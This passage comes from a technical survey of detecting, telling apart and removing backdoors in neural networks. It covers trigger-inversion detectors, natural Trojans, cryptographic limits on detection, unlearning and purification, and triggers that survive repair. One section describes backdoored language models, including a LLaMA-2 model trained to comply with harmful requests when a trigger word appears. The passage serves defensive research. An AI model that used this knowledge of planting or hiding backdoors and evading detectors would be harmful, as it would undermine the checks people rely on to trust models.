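Most of these tests used backdoors stronger than an attacker needs. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis instead chose roughly the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still succeeded about 90% of the time. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, that was 0.1%, or 50 altered images.

As published, BTI-DBF names a target for every model, so they had to give it a rule for calling a model clean. Their lenient rule flagged a model if more than a tenth of the altered images received the same label. With ten classes this is almost bound to happen, and the rule flagged every clean model. Even with this rule, the method found the backdoor and named the right target in only 72% of BadNets trials, 34% for WaNet, 32% for IAD, 6% for BppAttack and 4% for LC. A strict rule, which required all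 the altered images to receive the same label, still flagged clean models 60% of the time and lowered the BadNets rate to 12%.

Yang, Miller and Kesidis attribute the drop from the original results to the low poisoning rates, and BAN's measurements at different rates support this explanation. The rates may not explain the whole drop, because Yang et al. also used a different version of ResNet-18 for WaNet, IAD and BppAttack.

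Their own method also separates out benign features, but it learns a different mask for each class, using ten clean images of that class. A feature that identifies cats is of no use for recognising trucks, so a single mask for all classes is imprecise. When the detector searches for a trigger towards a given class, it penalises candidates that imitate that class's own features, so a trigger it finds is more likely to come from a backdoor.

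They added this penalty to several detectors. The best was MMBD, which looks for the input that favours each class most strongly over the runner-up. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised MMBD's detection rate from 82% to 92% for BadNets, from 30% to 76% for LC and from 0% to 36% for BppAttack. False alarms on clean models fell from 14% to 4%. However, the defender has to search every class again.

Inversion defences have also failed against some clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned training image keeps its correct label. Abad and colleagues tested BAN, UNICORN and Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-100, with ten backdoored models per setting. The detectors caught BadNets across different architectures but missed Narcissus, a clean-label attack, even when the attack succeeded. Bias against BAN is unlikely to explain this, since four of BAN's five authors took part in the study. *Checkerboard* (2026)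 reports that BTI-DBF also failed against its clean-label attack, in which the altered images were spread roughly evenly across the classes.

BTI-DBF does not always fail when a trigger covers the whole image and overlaps with its normal content, which is the reason *Checkerboard* suggests for its failure. In Yang, Miller and Kesidis's tests, BTI-DBF named the right target in all 50 trials with a faint chessboard pattern that also covered the whole image, although the poisoned training images in that attack had the wrong labels. Correct labels do not guarantee evasion either, since BAN detected 18 of 20 networks backdoored with the older LC attack.

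## Telling a planted trigger from a weakness the model has anyway

Several of the detectors compared above flagged networks that nobody had tampered with. An inversion method returns the best pattern it can find, whether or not an attacker planted one. The pattern is evidence of tampering only if the same search would probably not have found one as good in an untouched model.

### Four changes that can fool a classifier

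Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. Suppose that nearly every cow in its training pictures stood on grass and nearly every camel on sand. Someone who wants the model to label a camel "cow" then has several options.

An attacker who controlled the training could have put a yellow square on some of the camel pictures and labelled them "cow". The square is a planted trigger. It has nothing to do with cows, but adding it to almost any picture makes the model answer "cow" because the attacker trained the model to link the two.

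An attacker can create an adversarial perturbation without access to the model's training, but has to compute it for a specific image. A perturbation computed for one photograph of a camel usually fails on another.

A universal perturbation is a single faint pattern that changes the model's prediction for most pictures it is added to. In its original form it has no target label, so the model might label a camel as a cow and a horse as a dog.

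A natural Trojan comes from ordinary training. In this model, pasting a strip of turf under the camel might be enough to change the label to "cow". Like the yellow square, turf works on many pictures and always pushes the model towards the same label, but the model learned about turf from untampered photographs of cows.

An attacker can exploit the turf as easily as the square. For this reason, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) leaves intent out of its definition of a backdoor vulnerability, which covers both. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, and one fixed transformation must make it assign the target label to most inputs without changing what a person would recognise in them.

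### How common natural Trojans are

Tao, Wang and colleagues downloaded 56 normally trained models, mostly image classifiers, and searched them for weaknesses that nobody had planted but that work like known backdoor attacks. They found 315, with at least one in every model. In a standard VGG16 network, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, caused 93.82% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures to be classified as a single class. The planted trigger they compared it with covered 4.6% of the image. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the result on 90% of the test samples.

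Neural Cleanse found 24 of these weaknesses, and the best of three older scanners found 65. For a developer using those scanners to look for tampering, every one would have been a false alarm.

The figure of 315 rests on a generous definition, because the search included composite triggers, which replace about half of the picture with part of an image from another class. These worked 99.95% of the time on CIFAR-10 networks, but a picture that is half airplane arguably deserves the label "airplane". Patches are harder to dismiss, and they worked 88.31% of the time on average across 20 CIFAR-10 networks. Warps like WaNet's averaged only 31.50%. On this evidence, a warp that works almost every time is a much better sign of tampering than a patch that does.

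Weaknesses that nobody planted seem to come mainly from the training data. Tao, Wang and colleagues constructed triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks at once, then tried them on five others with different architectures. Most of the triggers still worked more than 70% of the time. As a rough check, a developer could try a recovered pattern on other models trained on the same public dataset. If it fools them all, the person who uploaded the suspect model probably didn't plant it, although someone may have poisoned the dataset.

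### Ex-Ray: comparing a trigger with the difference between two classes

Ex-Ray tests whether a candidate trigger found by a scanner such as ABS or Neural Cleanse is natural. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a clean ImageNet network that recognises hummingbirds and juncos. A patch of 25 by 25 pixels in the corner of the picture made the network classify 78% of the hummingbirds as juncos. When enlarged, the patch showed what looked like a junco's eyes and beak. It exploits features that the network should be using to tell the two birds apart, and Liu and colleagues argue that nobody should blame the model or its creator for that.

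Ex-Ray treats a trigger as natural if the features it changes are those that already separate the two classes. Suppose the scanner's trigger turns pictures of a victim class V into a target class T. The test then has three steps:

1. It finds the smallest mask m₁ over the activations of a late layer that separates V from T. For a picture v from V and a picture w from T, the mask must satisfy S_b((1 − m₁) ⊙ S_a(v) + m₁ ⊙ S_a(w)) = T and S_b(m₁ ⊙ S_a(v) + (1 − m₁) ⊙ S_a(w)) = V. In other words, swapping the selected features between the two pictures must swap their labels.
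2. It finds a second mask, m₂, in the same way, this time between pictures of V and the same pictures with the trigger added.
3. It measures the overlap by taking the smaller of the two mask values for each feature and adding them up. If the overlap is a large enough share of the smaller mask's total, the trigger counts as natural.

In an invented example, a layer has five features and the mask m₁ = (1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0.2), which adds up to 2. A trigger with m₂ = (0.9, 0.6, 0, 0.1, 0) has a total of 1.6 and an overlap with m₁ of 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. The overlap is 94% of the smaller mask's total, so the trigger looks natural. A trigger with m₂ = (0.1, 0, 1, 0.9, 0) has an overlap of only 0.1, or 5%, so it looks planted.

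The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger can succeed by hiding features of the victim class. A patch over the camel's hump, for example, adds nothing that looks like a cow. Since the defender has few pictures, the two masks can also differ by chance. Ex-Ray therefore classifies a trigger as natural if each mask can replace the other in more than 80% of cases. If every trigger the scanner found is natural, Ex-Ray classifies the model as clean.

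Liu and colleagues added Ex-Ray to ABS and tested the combination on models from TrojAI and ImageNet. The table shows their results for patch triggers. Each cell lists the figure for ABS alone first.

| Models | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2 | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 | 71.0 → 88.3 |
| TrojAI round 3 | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 | 70.2 → 87.0 |
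| TrojAI round 4 | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 | 44.2 → 85.9 |
| ImageNet | 7 → 7 of 7 | 7 → 0 of 17 | 70.8 → 100 |

With Instagram-style filters included, the gain ranged from 17 to 41 percentage points. With Neural Cleanse as the scanner, false alarms in round 2 fell from 332 to 73 and accuracy rose from 48% to 73%.

These gains are partly due to how the test was set up. Liu and colleagues let ABS accept large triggers so that it would miss few backdoors, which left Ex-Ray with many false alarms to remove. In round 4, a detector that labelled every model clean would have been right 78% of the time, so 44% is a very low starting point. Ex-Ray also discards some planted triggers, and in round 2 the number of missed backdoors rose from 22 to 78. A developer who can easily download a different model may prefer extra false alarms to extra missed backdoors.

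Ex-Ray wrongly flagged a clean model in which two traffic signs were so alike that a few arbitrary specks could change the model's classification from one to the other. The specks resembled no feature of either sign, so Ex-Ray classified them as a planted trigger. It also missed a backdoor in a model whose victim and target signs differed mainly in whether their border was red or white. The planted trigger was a red polygon, and Ex-Ray classified it as natural. Such overlap between triggers and natural features may not be rare, given InstantForget's finding that triggers tend to move activations in much the same direction as the target class's own features.

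### TrojAI's experiments on untampered models

Reese and colleagues use the term "natural vulnerabilities" because "Trojan" implies that someone intended to manipulate the model. They first counted how many of the teams' best detectors classified each clean model in a round correctly, then selected the models that no more than half of the detectors got right. In most rounds these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. The most was 36 out of 252, in round 5, while rounds 2, 11 and 12 had one or two each.

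Liu and colleagues give a higher figure for round 2, up to 40% of the 552 clean training models, because they counted every model in which a scanner could find a small natural trigger. Reese and colleagues counted models that still misled at least half of the teams' best detectors. By then, the teams had had time to learn to discount such triggers, as Liu and colleagues did with Ex-Ray.

Reese and colleagues compared the training settings of the misclassified models with those of 10,000 random subsets of models to find out what the misclassified models had in common. The misclassified models tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which means training on deliberately perturbed inputs to make a model more robust. In round 5, half of them came from one of 11 datasets, a collection of Amazon grocery reviews. Neither trend held in every round, and the detectors correctly classified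 many models with the same settings. The comparison also doesn't establish that the misclassified models contained natural Trojans.

In a second experiment, the researchers searched for such weaknesses directly by optimising patches to fool both clean and backdoored traffic-sign models from round 11. They tried three patch sizes, placed each patch either on the sign or in a corner of the background, and repeated the search from five random starting points. The smallest patches on the sign, covering 5% to 15% of it, matched the form of the planted triggers.

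Optimised patches had similar success rates on clean and backdoored models, except that some small patches did unusually well on backdoored models. In most of these cases, the optimisation had rediscovered the planted trigger. Of the patches that succeeded more than 80% of the time and whose source class had a planted trigger, 73% led to the same label as that trigger. Excluding these cases, no small patch on a sign had a success rate above 80%, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. The content of the patch also mattered, since black squares and random noise had no effect in the background and did worse than optimised patches on the signs.

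Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack, and that natural weaknesses did not distort the programme's scores. Their conclusion holds for round 11, but an 80% success rate is not a safe dividing line elsewhere, since the natural patch in VGG16 worked on 93.82% of pictures. The round 11 models had defences against adversarial attacks. Their patches also had to work in simulated rain and fog, which probably made natural weaknesses harder to exploit.

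The third experiment dealt with backgrounds and circumstances, as in the cow example. Reese and colleagues describe a model that learns to associate football pitches with schools. An adversary could build a pitch on a military base to make the model misclassify it in aerial photographs. To measure such weaknesses, they compare a class's error rate under two conditions:

S = (p − p′) / √(p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′))

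Here p and p′ are the error rates in groups of n and n′ images, and p\* is the error rate of the two groups combined. If the error rates are 30% and 20% with 1,000 images in each group, S is 5.2. With 100 images in each group, S is only 1.6, because chance could easily produce a gap of that size in groups that small.

They applied this to a network that sorted satellite images into about 60 types of site with 67% accuracy. For military facilities, images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning had a significantly different error rate from the rest, with a score of −14.3. The score indicates that the difference is real but does not measure its size, and they had picked the time window with the most extreme result out of many. They did not test whether backdoor detectors would flag such a model.

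There is even less evidence for large language models. The relevant chapter is titled "Natural Trojans For Large Language Models", but its experiments use planted triggers. Reese and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier word when producing the next one. They ran one harmful request, with and without the trigger, through a LLaMA-2 model that an attacker had trained to comply when the trigger was present. The model gave a lot of attention to the trigger when producing its reply. They then compared a clean Gemma-2 model with two backdoored versions, whose triggers were the words "thick" and "seriously", using five prompts for each word. Each word received more attention in the model where it was the trigger than in the other two.

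A defender could not repeat these measurements without already knowing the trigger. The chapter leaves natural Trojans in language models to future work.

### Functional recovery: any pattern that works

A developer who wants to repair a model may not need to know where a weakness came from. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) defines a goal called functional recovery, which ignores origin. A search succeeds if it returns any pattern whose ASR, measured on images outside the target class, is at least a chosen threshold τ, such as 0.9. Any such pattern is a functional trigger, whether or not it looks like the planted one.

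This standard suits repair, because any working trigger gives the developer a set of misclassified pictures to retrain on. Removing a natural Trojan is worthwhile in itself. When Tao, Wang and colleagues retrained a clean CIFAR-10 network against natural patches, the patches' success rate fell from 94.99% to 26.93% and the network's accuracy dropped by about two points. But natural Trojans may be harder to remove than planted ones. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored networks and then searched for triggers again. The average size of the smallest trigger had grown from 19 to 97 in the backdoored networks, but only from 25.8 to 60.2 in the clean ones. Even a successful repair may leave alternative triggers for the same backdoor.

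Functional recovery is weak evidence of intent, because the patch in the untouched VGG16 network would also pass with τ at 0.9. To accuse an uploader of tampering, a developer would also need to show, for example, that the trigger shares no features with its target class or that it fails on other models trained on the same data.

### Limits in principle

Better tests could narrow this gap, but theoretical work suggests they cannot close it. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can distinguish triggers from natural features without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet's training set, and the trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a picture contained a hat. The altered pictures were fairly plausible and still correctly labelled, so nothing in the data marked the hats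 as an attack.

This argument relies on examples and concerns training data, which a downloader does not have, but it also applies to finished models. A network trained on pictures of cats in hats is the same whether an attacker added the hats or they were in the original photographs. Every detector therefore needs an assumption about how planted triggers differ from natural features. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, and Ex-Ray assumes that it differs from the target class's own features. A yellow square on a stop sign satisfies both assumptions, so the argument gives no reason to think that these detectors will miss ordinary patch backdoors.

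Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature's strength as how much the model improves on images with that feature when one more such image is added to the training set. They prove that if the trigger is stronger than every other feature by a large enough margin, and their estimates of strength are accurate enough, the poisoned images are the exact solution to an optimisation problem, which they solve approximately in practice. In one CIFAR-10 test, removing the most suspicious tenth of the images raised accuracy on triggered images from 19.9% to 85.1%. The method required training 100,000 networks on random halves of the dataset, so a developer who has only the finished model cannot use it.

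*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to prove limits on detection. It calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Assuming secure digital signatures exist, the paper proves that an attacker can add such a backdoor to any model if the defender can only run it. A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Finding even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ would amount to forging a signature, so no efficient search by queries alone can recover the trigger.

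That theorem does not cover a developer who has the weights. For this case, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that backdoors can be undetectable in two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features, and networks with one hidden layer of random weights. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. The proofs assume that certain problems about lattices, or about finding a hidden cluster in a random graph, are hard to solve. They do not cover deep networks such as ResNet-18. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also note that backdoors planted by poisoning the training data, the usual method in experiments, are probably not undetectable in this sense, because statistical defences can expose them.

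*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to deep networks under a different condition. The developer must expect the model to arrive obfuscated, which means scrambled so that it computes the same function but nobody can understand how. Companies might do this to protect trade secrets. If one-way functions and a strong form of scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, an attacker can hide a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone with all the weights. Cryptographers have candidates for both but have not proved that either exists. The version for language models also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary text.

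Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. A developer who downloads an ordinary ResNet does not expect obfuscated weights and could refuse a model that had them.

Inversion might well find a pattern that fools an undetectably backdoored network. But the search would have to do about equally well on honestly trained networks, because otherwise its results would distinguish the two. The developer would therefore have a working trigger but no evidence of whether someone had planted it.

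Hwang and Seok's result, from October 2026, is about how many queries a search needs. In their setting, the defender knows the target label and has a list of candidate triggers and a list of H possible models, one of which is the real one. Each query applies one candidate trigger to a picture and returns only the predicted class. The defender has unlimited computing power.

They construct two families of models, FAST and SLOW. Each candidate has the same success rate on corresponding models in the two families, and each query produces every label equally often across both. The families differ in which models give which wrong label. In FAST, successive queries can keep halving the main group of possible models, as in a number-guessing game. In SLOW, the worst case eliminates only one model at a time. For H of 24 or more, the best strategies need

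log₂(2H/3) queries for FAST and H/3 − 1 for SLOW.

With 48 possible models, one family needs 5 queries and the other needs 15. With about 1.6 million, they need 20 and 524,287. If each query revealed only whether the target label had come up, both families would need H − 1 queries, where H is the number of possible models. Hwang and Seok also trained CIFAR-10 networks to behave like both families, for H up to 48, and the networks' responses matched the theory exactly.

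The result rules out using a trigger's success rate to judge how many queries it would take to find the trigger. It applies most directly to models behind an online interface, because a developer with the weights can use gradients. No real defender has a complete list of possible models. The families are also artificial, so the theorem does not show whether ordinary backdoors are closer to FAST or to SLOW.

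### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered adding random noise to every input, which can disable a trigger if the defender knows how much the trigger changes the input. But an attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that withstands it. Further training may not remove the backdoor either. The same researchers show that their signature-based backdoors can survive it.

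Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, take a different approach, which they compare to washing one's hands without being able to see the germs. They start with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, so that u cancels out. If errors in the three steps are independent, the answer is right at least 0.85³, or 61%, of the time, and a majority vote over many repetitions is almost certain to be right. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one pair of numbers gains nothing, because the user never submits that pair directly.

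Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that similar methods can neutralise backdoors, including undetectable ones, without access to the model's weights. The guarantees hold only for tasks where the correct labels are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, or to one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. No such function is known for deciding whether a photograph shows a cow.

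## Unlearning the recovered trigger, and whether the backdoor is then gone

No such guarantee exists for image classifiers, so the case for repairing them rests on experiments. The usual repair is unlearning, which trains the model further on pictures that contain the recovered trigger but have their correct labels, to weaken the link between the trigger and the target label.

Neural Cleanse (2019) repaired each network by fine-tuning it for a single pass over a tenth of the original training data, with the recovered trigger stamped on a fifth of those pictures. This brought every planted trigger's success rate below 7% and reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most 3.6 percentage points.

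They also repeated the fine-tuning with clean pictures only. In the four BadNets networks, the planted trigger still worked more than 93% of the time, so the stamped pictures made the difference. In the two Trojan Attack networks, fine-tuning on clean pictures alone cut the planted trigger's success rate to about 11% and 0%. The recovered trigger in those two networks relied on mostly different neurons from the planted one, so it may have contributed little to removing the backdoor.

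### Two repairs that use a trigger generator

BTI-DBF, the method that starts from benign features, produces a generator G that adds a trigger to any clean image. Xu and colleagues built two defences on it. The unlearning defence adjusts the network's weights to minimise the sum of

ℓ(f(x), y) + ℓ(f(G(x)), y) + ‖S_a(x) − S_a(G(x))‖

over clean images x with correct labels y. The first term preserves ordinary accuracy, and the second teaches the network the right label for the triggered version. The third pulls the features of the two versions together. Without it, the network could learn to output the right label while its feature extractor still responded to the trigger, and a developer who later attached a new classifier might inherit that response, as happened with the Swedish traffic signs.

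The purification defence trains a second generator, R, to undo the first, and passes every input through it. R's loss for triggered images is

ℓ(f(R(G(x))), y) + ‖S_a(x) − S_a(R(G(x)))‖ + ‖x − R(G(x))‖

so the purified image should match the original in label, features and pixels. The full loss adds the same three terms with R(x) in place of R(G(x)), because R should leave an untriggered picture alone. When Xu and colleagues dropped these extra terms in a BadNets test, benign accuracy fell sharply, since R was then free to distort the whole image.

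A purifier can also help detect triggered inputs. The developer compares the network's predictions for the raw and purified versions of each input and flags any disagreement. On CIFAR-10, this caught between 88.5% and 99.0% of triggered images, depending on the attack, and at least 90% of the flagged images carried a trigger. That share would be much lower in ordinary use, where triggers are rare. If the BadNets test contained equal numbers of clean and triggered images, about 7% of the clean ones were flagged. At that rate, if one input in a thousand carried a trigger, there would be about 70 false alarms for every real one.

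### Searching again after each repair

G only approximates the attacker's trigger, so a network can unlearn everything G produces and still respond to the real one. Xu and colleagues therefore alternate between inversion and repair for five rounds. In each round they learn a new mask, train the generator on the partly repaired network, and repair the network again. The next round may then find any part of the backdoor that survived. The purification defence works similarly. From the second round on, it computes the generator's loss on purified features, which favours triggers that the current purifier fails to remove.

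The table shows the planted trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 after unlearning, in per cent.

| Attack | Without alternation | With alternation |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 21.54 | 1.36 |
| Blended | 31.79 | 7.92 |
| WaNet | 10.51 | 0.94 |
| IAD | 6.84 | 1.22 |
| BppAttack | 42.31 | 5.02 |

Unlearning without alternation fails Xu and colleagues' 10% standard on four of the five attacks. Alternation lowers benign accuracy by at most 1.7 points. Xu and colleagues don't report a version trained for the same length of time against a fixed generator, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. For the purifier, alternation made a large difference on BadNets (16.27% to 1.23%) and IAD (21.18% to under 4%), but almost none on BppAttack.

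Alternating between searching for the trigger and unlearning it does not make up for a poor search. When Xu and colleagues set the mask to 0, which marked every feature as suspect for the generator, the BadNets trigger still worked 35.08% of the time after unlearning, and the BppAttack trigger 84.44%.

### How the repairs compare

Xu and colleagues compared unlearning with four other ways of repairing a network:

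- NAD (neural attention distillation) fine-tunes the suspect network to imitate a cleaner "teacher" network. It matches the two networks' attention maps, which record where in the image a layer's activations are strong.
- I-BAU searches for a small change that causes as many errors as possible on clean images, trains the network to withstand it, and repeats. It never tries to reproduce the attacker's trigger.
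- AWM masks the weights that are most sensitive to a trigger.
- FeatureRE reverses the activations that its mask selects.

The table gives averages over six attacks on CIFAR-10 and five each on German traffic signs (GTSRB) and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Each cell shows benign accuracy, then ASR, in per cent.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8 / 97.5 | 97.3 / 99.9 | 71.4 / 99.9 |
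| NAD | 90.9 / 23.7 | 94.4 / 1.8 | 68.2 / 31.1 |
| I-BAU | 90.4 / 3.3 | 95.7 / 0.0 | 62.3 / 80.9 |
| AWM | 90.6 / 18.9 | 96.1 / 32.7 | 68.1 / 44.1 |
| FeatureRE | 93.0 / 31.1 | 95.8 / 54.8 | 70.6 / 56.3 |
| BTI-DBF, unlearning | 91.3 / 3.5 | 94.8 / 0.1 | 68.5 / 6.1 |
| BTI-DBF, purification | 89.7 / 1.9 | 93.9 / 0.5 | 67.3 / 5.0 |

Both BTI-DBF defences, unlearning and purification, kept the attack success rate below 10% in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. Unlearning always reduced accuracy by less than five percentage points, and purification by less than six.

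On the small images, I-BAU did as well as BTI-DBF. Both kept every ASR below 10% on CIFAR-10. On traffic signs, I-BAU preserved more accuracy against all five attacks, and the two methods' ASRs differed by less than 0.4 points. BTI-DBF was clearly better on ImageNet, where I-BAU left four of the five triggers working more than 95% of the time. Against Blended, I-BAU cut accuracy from 72.38% to 53.47% and still left an ASR of 98.41%. Xu and colleagues ran I-BAU with its default settings, which may not suit larger images.

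FeatureRE's averages hide a sharp split. On CIFAR-10 it reduced WaNet's ASR to 0.02% and IAD's to 0.39%, but left BppAttack at 100%.

The two alternatives to BTI-DBF's purifier are simpler. ShrinkPad shrinks the image slightly and pads the edges, which can disable a trigger that depends on exact position. Februus cuts out a suspicious region and fills it in. On traffic signs with a BadNets patch, ShrinkPad reduced the ASR to 0% and kept accuracy at 96.38%, three points higher than with the purifier. Against WaNet on CIFAR-10, however, it left the ASR at 96.56% and more than halved accuracy. Februus reduced accuracy on ImageNet to between 33% and 42%. A developer who happened to know that the trigger was a small patch could therefore use a method that needs much less compute than BTI-DBF.

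Neither BTI-DBF defence needs a target label, so both can handle all-to-all attacks. Unlearning reduced the ASR of five such attacks below 3%. Xu and colleagues also built a BadNets variant to defeat their own method, by training the suspect features to classify clean images correctly. Unlearning still reduced the variant's ASR to 0.78%.

### Backdoors that overlap with ordinary features

BTI-DBF did worse when other researchers chose the attacks. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) repaired CIFAR-10 networks with eight backdoors. After unlearning, the average attack success rate was 16.8% with BTI-DBF, 28.1% with Neural Cleanse and 33.8% with I-BAU. BTI-DBF lowered accuracy by 4.8 points and Neural Cleanse by only 0.7.

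Most of BTI-DBF's average attack success rate comes from SIG, a clean-label attack that overlays faint stripes. The SIG trigger still worked 83.26% of the time after BTI-DBF, 93.62% after I-BAU and 99.57% after Neural Cleanse. Refool, which uses fake reflections as its trigger, still worked 20.6% of the time after BTI-DBF. BTI-DBF reduced the success rate of Narcissus, another clean-label attack, to 1.44%, compared with 80.88% after Neural Cleanse.

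Zhu and colleagues attribute such failures to low orthogonality, meaning that the backdoor and the ordinary task change the network's weights in overlapping directions. A method that tries to separate benign features from suspect ones then cannot do so cleanly.

Results in these comparisons vary a lot. I-BAU reduced the Blended attack's success rate to 0.56% in Xu and colleagues' test but only to 46.4% in this one. Zhu and colleagues report a rate of 5.6% for BTI-DBF against Blended in one table and 82.6% in another. The accuracies also differ, so the two figures probably come from separate runs, and a developer has only one run to rely on.

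### The idea of a backdoor region

These figures all measure how often the planted trigger still works. If other patterns can also activate the backdoor, a low rate doesn't show that it is gone, and *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* argues that many can.

A network discards most of the detail in a picture. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, which the ResNet-18 networks in these experiments reduce to 512 features. Many different images therefore have almost the same features, and the final classifier cannot tell them apart. If the planted trigger works by moving an image's features into a region that the classifier labels as the target, any other change that moves them there will work too. The paper calls this region the backdoor region and any such change an alternative trigger. Unlearning one trigger may therefore leave others that still work.

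Let d be the direction from the average features of clean images to the average features of triggered ones. The final layer computes each label's score as a weighted sum of the features. If the target label's weights have a large component v along d, moving the features a distance λ in that direction adds about v · λ to the target's score, whatever change to the image caused the move.

The researchers checked this on a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor by shifting the features of 100 clean images along d. Before the shift, the network gave the target label an average probability of about 7%. Shifting the features 60% as far as the trigger moves them raised the probability to about 90%, and shifting them the full distance raised it to nearly 100%.

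They then repaired CIFAR-10 networks with NAD and with BAN, the detector that adds noise to a network's weights. To repair a network, BAN fine-tunes it to classify clean images correctly despite the most damaging noise. This fine-tuning should weaken the backdoor's neurons. Finally, they searched each repaired network for patterns that produce the target label and move the features along d.

The table gives success rates after repair, in per cent. With ten classes, chance is about 10%.

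| Backdoor | Planted trigger after BAN | Other patterns after BAN | Planted trigger after NAD | Other patterns after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73 | 80.88 | 8.92 | 63.38 |
| Blended | 9.44 | 87.48 | 7.86 | 79.11 |
| WaNet | 8.58 | 81.96 | 10.37 | 68.06 |
| IAD | 21.13 | 74.22 | 10.43 | 85.02 |

The planted triggers' success rates fell back to roughly chance level, except for IAD after BAN, but the other patterns usually succeeded. NAD even had help that a downloader would lack, because the researchers trained its teacher on the complete unpoisoned dataset. A developer who could do that would use the teacher instead of the suspect network.

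Fine-tuning on the planted trigger itself, with correct labels, gave similar results. The planted trigger's success rate fell to near chance for all attacks except IAD, but other patterns often remained highly effective. Fine-tuning on the alternative patterns did not help either. On the BadNets network, those patterns still worked 97.70% of the time afterwards.

### The missing test on a clean network

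These results would be strong evidence of a surviving backdoor if the same search failed on networks that never had one, but the paper does not report that test. Its clean networks were tested only with the planted triggers, which worked at chance level, as expected for patterns the networks had never seen.

The test matters because the search uses the repaired network's gradients to fit a separate pattern to each image. In the main experiments, the search could change each colour value by up to 32 levels out of 255. The appendix gives 8 as the default, and it is unclear which limit applied to the BAN and NAD results. Ordinary adversarial perturbations within limits like these fool most undefended image networks, whether or not they contain a backdoor. A clean network might therefore have produced figures as high as those in the table.

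The definition of the backdoor region does not settle the matter either. The region contains every set of features that the classifier assigns to the target label, including those of genuine pictures of the target class, so every clean classifier also has such a region for each of its labels.

The researchers recognise that an attack can reach the target label without using the backdoor, so their search rewards movement along d. This reward barely changed the success rate on the unrepaired BadNets network, where an ordinary targeted search succeeded on 99.89% of images and the guided search on 99.78%. The guided patterns did move the features further along d. But if d also points towards the target class's natural features, as *InstantForget*'s measurements suggest, this movement does not prove that a pattern uses the backdoor.

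Results on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, do suggest that the planted backdoor matters. The ordinary search with a limit of 8 levels succeeded on 91.50% of images for the network with a Blended backdoor, 50.56% for WaNet, 34.49% for BadNets and 10.70% for IAD. The networks had the same architecture, data and target label, so something about the backdoors probably caused the differences. But without a clean network for comparison, it is unclear whether Blended made its network easier to fool or IAD training made its network harder to fool.

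Some of the backdoors were also weak before repair. With 10% of the training images poisoned, WaNet's trigger worked only 60.29% of the time on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, compared with 99.59% in Xu and colleagues' network. Repairing a weakly backdoored network is an easier test than repairing a strongly backdoored one.

The experiments show that a low success rate for the planted trigger is little evidence that other attacks on the same label will fail. It is still unknown whether those attacks exploit the planted backdoor. The practical danger is limited for now, because an attacker needs the repaired network's gradients to compute a new pattern for every image, and someone with that access could attack a clean network in the same way. A single alternative pattern that worked on most images would be more worrying, and the researchers leave the search for one to future work.

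### Testing whether the backdoor comes back

Zhu and colleagues instead test the repaired network by briefly fine-tuning it on at most five images that carry the planted trigger and the attacker's label. If the network relearns the backdoor from so few images, the repair has probably left traces of it. For comparison, they report that clean networks strongly resist this retuning. In a second test, an attacker who can only query the repaired network trains a small generator to find patterns that reactivate the backdoor.

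They also repaired networks using the real trigger with correct labels, which a defender could do only if they knew the trigger. This estimates what unlearning could achieve if inversion were perfect. The table shows average percentages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10. PAM is an earlier defence designed to resist reactivation, and BI-BAU is Zhu and colleagues' own defence.

| Repair | Accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after retuning | ASR of query attack |
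|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real trigger | 87.4 | 0.4 | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9 | 25.5 | 68.3 | 56.2 |
| PAM | 83.1 | 12.9 | 45.2 | 30.7 |
| BI-BAU | 84.2 | 3.9 | 12.5 | 5.8 |

BTI-DBF's repair left WaNet with an attack success rate (ASR) of 8.0%, but retuning raised it to 97.7%. The repair held for ISSBA, the attack that hides different noise in each image, where retuning raised the ASR only from 1.8% to 2.3%.

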